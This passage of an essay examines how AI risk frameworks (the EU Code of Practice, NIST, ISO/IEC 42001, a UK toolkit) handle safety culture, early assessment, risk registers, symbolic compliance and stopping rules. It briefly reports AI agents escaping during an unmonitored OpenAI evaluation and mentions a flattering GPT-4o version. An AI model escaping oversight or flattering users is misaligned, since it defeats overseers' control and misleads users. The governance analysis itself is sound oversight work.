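The experts inferred how responsibly each company behaves from its published policies, technical reports, scores on standard safety tests and known incidents, and from a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. One of the 37 indicators, on reporting culture and the treatment of whistleblowers, directly concerns culture. The institute did not survey the companies' staff, so nobody knows how employees of the highest- and lowest-ranked companies would answer the questions put to nuclear workers.

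Some indicators depend on the institute's own views. One is whether a company's leaders endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another is whether the company answered the questionnaire. The experts could weight the evidence however they chose, and the institute published only their average grades, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

Published policy is a weak measure of culture partly because a company can change it quickly. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, and one of the improvements the institute praised was a more detailed safety framework. A framework can be real progress, since staff can hold managers to it, but a few people can write one in a month, while the habits of thousands of employees take much longer to change. The institute also calls companies' stated commitments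 "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because the public reassurances of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial behaviour or the laws those companies support.

OpenAI's experience shows how much a rating can miss. Using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, the institute ranked it first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of evaluations and worked with outside testers. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped during one of those evaluations, which nobody was monitoring. The failure lay in how OpenAI ran its tests, whereas the index had measured what it tested for. As with Snorre Alpha, a favourable assessment came shortly before a serious incident in the activity it covered.

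The comparison has limits. A C+ is not a strong grade, and the institute had also told OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before staff used them widely, which was close to the problem that occurred. One incident is also too little evidence to tell whether companies with higher grades have fewer failures.

An outside body could put the nuclear industry's survey questions to a random sample of staff at every large AI developer, keep their names secret and publish each company's results. It could report the answers of managers and of teams that run dangerous tests separately, provided those teams were large enough to keep individuals anonymous. Companies would have to agree to take part or be required to, and managers might press staff to give flattering answers. Even so, a company's board could learn from the survey that most people on a team were afraid to report a mistake,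 which it could not learn from published policies.

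## How AI risk frameworks include culture and early assessment

Official frameworks for managing AI risk now cover both culture and early assessment, though they mostly let companies decide how to address them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed and the most closely tied to the law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, and a British government toolkit helps organisations that adopt AI tools.

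| Framework | Who it is for | What it says about culture | When assessment starts | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most advanced models (safety chapter) | Seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture | During development, at points the developer chooses | The EU's AI Office |
| NIST framework | Any organisation | Policies that encourage critical thinking and putting safety first | Before an organisation decides whether to build a system | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it |
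| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation | Commitment from leaders and a way to report concerns | At the planning stage, with later repeats | Certification auditors |
| UK toolkit | Organisations that adopt AI tools | Questions about trust, workload and pressure | Once an organisation has identified a need for a tool | The organisation itself |

### Assessment during development

The Code's safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could soon pass that threshold.

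Under Measure 1.2, developers run quick risk evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. A trigger point may be a date, an amount of computing used in training, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what it can access. Developers also carry out a full risk assessment at least once before they put the model on the market. They identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A worrying result at a trigger point can lead developers to do the full assessment earlier.

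For example, a developer might run quick evaluations each time the computing power used in training doubles, and again before engineers first connect the model to the internet. This partly covers dangers that arise before release. But OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, so testing at more points helps only if the developer runs the tests safely.

Developers choose their own trigger points and must justify them in a safety framework, which the AI Office can read without redactions. An official could check whether a developer kept to its plan by comparing the listed trigger points with the dates in its test records, but would find it harder to show that the points were too far apart.

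### Four responsibilities and the resources to carry them out

Measure 8.1 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities, which resemble the three lines of defence plus separate oversight by the board.

| Responsibility | Who should have it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | It supervises the whole process |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | They also manage the response to serious incidents |
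| Support and monitoring | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer | This person must not also run research or products |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | This person reports to the board or another independent body |

The AI Office will presume that a company has met the measure if it adopts this arrangement. A company can also divide the duties differently, as long as it covers all four. The rules for small companies are simpler.

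An inspector can check part of this from an organisation chart, which would show whether the chief risk officer also runs a product, but not whether anyone listens to that officer. Measure 8.2 therefore requires management to ensure that people with these duties have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Safety work, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, competes for computing power with the development of new models. An inspector could check compliance by comparing what the safety staff requested over a year with what they received.

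By the end of 2025, many developers had published little about who checks their decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of 12 companies against practices from other hazardous industries. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and eight for having an executive risk officer. But ten scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

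The median score for governance was 20%, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%. This gap was wider than for any other part of risk management, probably because board committees and internal audit are long established in banking and aviation. Developers could adopt them without new research. Some may already have done so without disclosing it, and the scores would miss this because they cover only published documents.

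The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It gives less attention to resources and culture, on the grounds that the division of responsibilities most needs clarification. That choice is debatable, because a company can more easily tell whether it has a chief risk officer than whether its culture is healthy.

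### Seven indicators of a healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3 of the Code requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture and gives seven examples of what one looks like. The Code does not specify how to check for them, but an inspector could look for evidence such as the following.

| Indicator in the Code | Evidence an inspector could request | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Records of meetings, and interviews about what staff remember | A speech costs a leader very little |
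| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Written objections and managers' replies | People may object only to minor matters |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules, and who decides the pay of safety reviewers | Promotions may reward fast launches whatever the bonus rules say |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | The questions, response rates and results for each team | A good average can hide one frightened team |
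| Staff use internal reporting channels, and managers act on reports | The number of reports, response times and outcomes | Many trivial reports can hide a lack of serious ones |
| The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year | Dated messages and the published policy | Staff may not read them |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks | The later pay, promotion and dismissal of those people | The company may give another reason for a dismissal |

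The surveys and reporting channels are the most useful of the seven indicators because they produce figures that a company can compare from year to year. In line with Edmondson's hospital research, the Code treats active use of reporting channels as a good sign, so a company with no reports would do badly on this indicator.

However, the list only gives examples. A company could meet two of them and argue that its culture is healthy for other reasons, and an inspector would have no fixed standard to apply.

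Companies' published frameworks include little about culture. Eight of the 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 10% or less in this area. The chip-maker Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for making risk part of engineers' daily work, asking engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. Drills are a promising practice to copy because an outsider can watch one and see whether people know whom to call.

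### Legal status and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act obligations behind it are legally binding. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission confirms that companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. By April 2026, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not on the list, so it must show compliance another way.

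The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

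On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The office has also introduced a complaints tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

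Examining a company's culture takes longer than reading its framework, because inspectors need to interview staff and trace particular decisions through the records. The European Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit.

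Officials have limited staff, and Martino Lena argues that they also judge companies partly by the companies' own criteria. A developer decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and it does not have to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without requiring companies to make the same ones.

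GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that developers test for biological risks using different methods and baselines, so officials struggle to compare the results. Officials also have limited information about how companies escalate and respond to worrying findings. Several of the warnings in earlier AI failures had no effect because organisations did not escalate or respond to them.

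### NIST's GOVERN 4 and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four parts, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The fourth section of Govern, known as GOVERN 4, is about culture, and describes three results that an organisation should achieve:

- GOVERN 4.1: its policies and practices encourage critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset" from design through to use.
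- GOVERN 4.2: its teams document the risks and possible effects of their systems and tell others about them.
- GOVERN 4.3: its practices make it possible to test systems, identify incidents and share information.

For GOVERN 4.1, an accompanying playbook suggests measures such as involving legal and risk staff from the start of design, protecting whistleblowers, and using audits or red-teaming to counter groupthink. The Map part helps an organisation initially decide whether to build the system. This decision comes before most of the EU's trigger points, at the stage when the developers of the American health-care model could have questioned their use of spending as a measure of illness.

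NIST does not inspect or certify companies, but its framework can have legal effects if other rules refer to it. For example, a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially follow NIST's guidance. A court or customer could check when risk staff first attended a project's meetings and whether the team described the risks before the launch or only afterwards, but could not measure the team's mindset.

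The framework covers every kind of AI, so other groups have written more specific advice. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that the head of research report to the chief executive, and the chief risk officer to the board or its risk committee. The chief risk officer could then tell directors about a risk without going through the chief executive.

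ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI in which organisations assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, give staff a way to report concerns, and carry out internal audits. Unlike ISO 31000, it allows for certification by an outside auditor. The certificate confirms that the management system meets the standard, but not that any particular model is safe. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such standards mainly address AI built for narrow purposes, and that most predate today's general-purpose models.

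### The UK toolkit for hidden risks

The other frameworks give little guidance on how an ordinary office should identify its own risks. UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) is a practical guide for organisations introducing AI tools. It comes from the team behind Assist, a generative AI tool that helps civil servants with communications work. The team began piloting Assist in November 2023, and more than 200 government organisations have since used it.

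The team uses "hidden" risks to mean unintended consequences that people do not notice until they cause an obvious problem. In one of its invented examples, a manager uses AI to score job applications. Her employer requires her to check the scores but makes training optional. She finds the scores plausible and assumes her employer would not provide an unreliable tool, so she changes nothing. If every manager does the same, a bias in the tool will affect the whole organisation's recruitment, even though a person approved each decision.

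The toolkit sorts hidden risks into six categories and provides a list of questions for each.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example of a question, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | People use inaccurate or mediocre output | Will time pressure stop people from checking? |
| Task-tool mismatch | People use the tool for jobs it does badly | Do users know what the tool is for? |
| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | The tool worries staff or sends them the wrong message | Could staff see it as a threat to their jobs? |
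| Workflow and organisational challenges | New ways of working create extra work or remove useful skills | Will people have only demanding tasks left? |
| Ethics | The tool breaches rights, laws or ethical standards | How quickly could we spot a harm? |
| Human connection and overreliance | People lose valuable contact with others or depend too much on technology | Which tasks need a person? |

An organisation works through five steps. It sets up a working group with varied skills, uses the questions to find risks, decides which matter most, plans how to reduce and monitor them, and keeps reviewing the results. The group uses a spreadsheet as a risk register, where it lists each risk and the action it is taking. UK Government Communications compares the exercise to a pre-mortem. The questions add some structure, because a group that would otherwise think only about accuracy also has to consider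 workload and job security.

There is little evidence that the toolkit prevents harm. It draws on behavioural science and consultation with experts, and its method has been used on Assist. According to the toolkit, Assist has saved thousands of hours, but this is a benefit of the tool, not of the risk exercise. To test the exercise, researchers could give the toolkit to some departments before they introduce an AI tool, let others plan as usual, and later compare the problems each group missed.

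### From a vague worry to a register entry

Risk registers often contain entries such as "Reviewers lack time before release. Likelihood: medium. Owner: safety team. Action: encourage early engagement." This entry doesn't define when the risk becomes serious, and the safety team may have no power to change the release date.

For the company that plans to release a chatbot about medicines, a more useful entry might look like this.

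| Part of the entry | What it says |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The company can release the chatbot before reviewers have finished testing it |
| Risk | A user takes a dangerous dose on the chatbot's advice. Severity is high, and likelihood is uncertain until the tests are complete |
| Owner | The head of product, who sets the release date |
| Measurable sign | Reviewer-days available before release, divided by reviewer-days needed |
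| Threshold | Below 1.2 when reviewers receive the final version |
| Action agreed beforehand | The owner adds reviewers or postpones the release until the figure reaches 1.2 |
| Who measures it | The head of review, who does not report to the owner |
| Exceptions | Only the chief executive can grant one, in writing, with a copy to the board's risk committee |

Suppose the reviewers have 40 tests to complete and each takes half a day, for a total of 20 reviewer-days. Two reviewers with 12 working days each have 24 reviewer-days, 20% more than they need. They can use the extra time to repeat tests after engineers correct a fault.

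If the engineers deliver the final version four days late, the two reviewers have only 16 reviewer-days and the figure falls to 0.8. Under the agreed rule, the head of product can bring in a third qualified reviewer (3 × 8 = 24) or postpone the release by four days (2 × 12 = 24). Either choice restores the figure to 1.2 without the reviewers having to prove that the chatbot is dangerous.

The head of product is the right owner because they can change the date. But an owner under pressure could also improve the figure by cutting the list to 26 tests, which would need only 13 reviewer-days (16 / 13 = 1.23). So the company should let only the reviewers shorten the list and require them to record why. Reviewers could also rush, so somebody should occasionally repeat a few of their tests.

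The threshold of 1.2 is an initial guess. After several releases, the company can compare it with the time reviewers actually needed. The entry also deals only with a shortage of time, so it would not have helped with the flattering version of GPT-4o, where the problem was a missing test.

### Symbolic compliance

A company could fill in a risk register, appoint a chief risk officer and hold a yearly survey without making its models any safer. This is the most serious objection to the frameworks, and it predates modern AI.

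In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors of large organisations can rarely inspect the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. This encourages organisations to produce records that are easy to audit. Power described two ways this can go wrong. Staff may keep the audit separate from the real work, so that neither affects the other, or they may concentrate on whatever they can document, so that the audit changes the work too much.

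An AI developer might employ a few people to write its safety framework while its engineers carry on as before. Its researchers might also choose tests that give a neat score instead of open-ended exploration, which is harder to report but may be more likely to reveal a new danger. Power's argument explains how audits can become rituals, but it does not show how often they do.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in September 2006 shows how much harm this can cause. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. Less than two years earlier, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

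Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident for the British government. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

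Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but evidence from before the accident supports it. The hot pipe and the fuel system had been close together for decades, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004. The safety case may even have done harm, because people who believe experts have already examined a danger have less reason to look for it themselves.

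Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand, with the people who operate a system helping to write them. His advice is relevant to AI because OpenAI now wants developers to write safety cases too. An AI model could now produce hundreds of pages of plausible argument in an afternoon, so the length of a safety case is an even weaker sign of careful thought than it once was.

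Like Silbey, Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something that managers can install. In their view, culture affects what people feel able to do, such as whether a junior pilot can overrule a senior one, but does not itself carry out safety work. A company could tick off the Code's seven indicators and still miss how its culture affects what staff feel able to do.

### Independent checks, staff surveys and fixed stopping rules

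Defenders of the frameworks can reply that some kinds of evidence are harder for companies to fake, such as a check by independent outsiders. Such a check helps only if the outsiders examine the system as well as the documents about it. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without checking it properly. At an AI developer, outside checkers could choose a few past releases at random and trace what happened to each warning.

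The Code gives outside evaluators some protection. Signatories must give suitable evaluators free access to models already on the market, may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. This goes further than companies' own promises. None of the 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contained a commitment not to interfere with outside findings. Officials are also working out who is qualified to do these evaluations, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on the question.

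Staff surveys can reveal a gap between policy and practice. If a company's framework promises an anonymous reporting channel and only a third of its reviewers know how to use it, the promise is mostly symbolic. But even a survey run by an outside body could miss rule-breaking that staff no longer notice, as Statoil's survey did before the Snorre Alpha blowout.

Stopping rules are the strongest of the three replies. Measure 4.1 requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also leave a safety margin in case their tests underestimate the model or a safeguard fails. Under Measure 4.2, they may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Setting a limit in advance guards against the kind of drift that happened at NASA.

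A stopping rule is also harder to follow just for show, because obeying it costs money. A company that delays a valuable model when the model reaches a limit shows outsiders more about its priorities than any policy would.

However, the rule's effectiveness depends on the limit, which each company sets for itself. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure it. In its framework, xAI said only that it "may" shut down a system temporarily if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". A company can also relax a limit before reaching it. The Code makes such changes more visible by requiring a record of how and why each framework changed. Developers must also tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for going ahead.

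### What the experts say is missing

More than 30 specialists contributed to a list of unsolved problems in managing the risks of advanced AI. Ziosi and colleagues sort them into three kinds. In the first, scientists do not yet agree on the answer. In the second, the practices of AI developers conflict with established risk management. In the third, people agree on what to do but do not do it properly. More research could help with the first kind, but organisations would also have to change their behaviour to solve the third.

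To keep its scope manageable, the paper leaves out communication, monitoring and reporting, known as risk governance in other proposals. These are the parts of risk management that depend most on culture. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a short list of problems in an area may only mean that researchers have not studied it enough.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that culture, leadership and incentives affect how companies manage risk, and notes that some developers have internal panels to review new systems. It also describes growing public reporting, with at least 20 developers having published reports on their risk management under a voluntary G7 scheme. These reports make it easier to compare what companies say they do, but outsiders can seldom check them against what companies actually do because audits of whole organisations are still uncommon.

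Researchers also know little about why organisations fail to use existing safeguards. Some recent AI incidents were probably preventable with established methods such as monitoring and red-teaming, so better methods alone would not have been enough. The Code could eventually provide some of the missing evidence. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within ten. Their reports must cover the chain of events and the root causes. If companies also had to describe who had noticed the danger and what happened to the warning, the AI Office could look for organisational causes across many incidents instead of a few famous ones.
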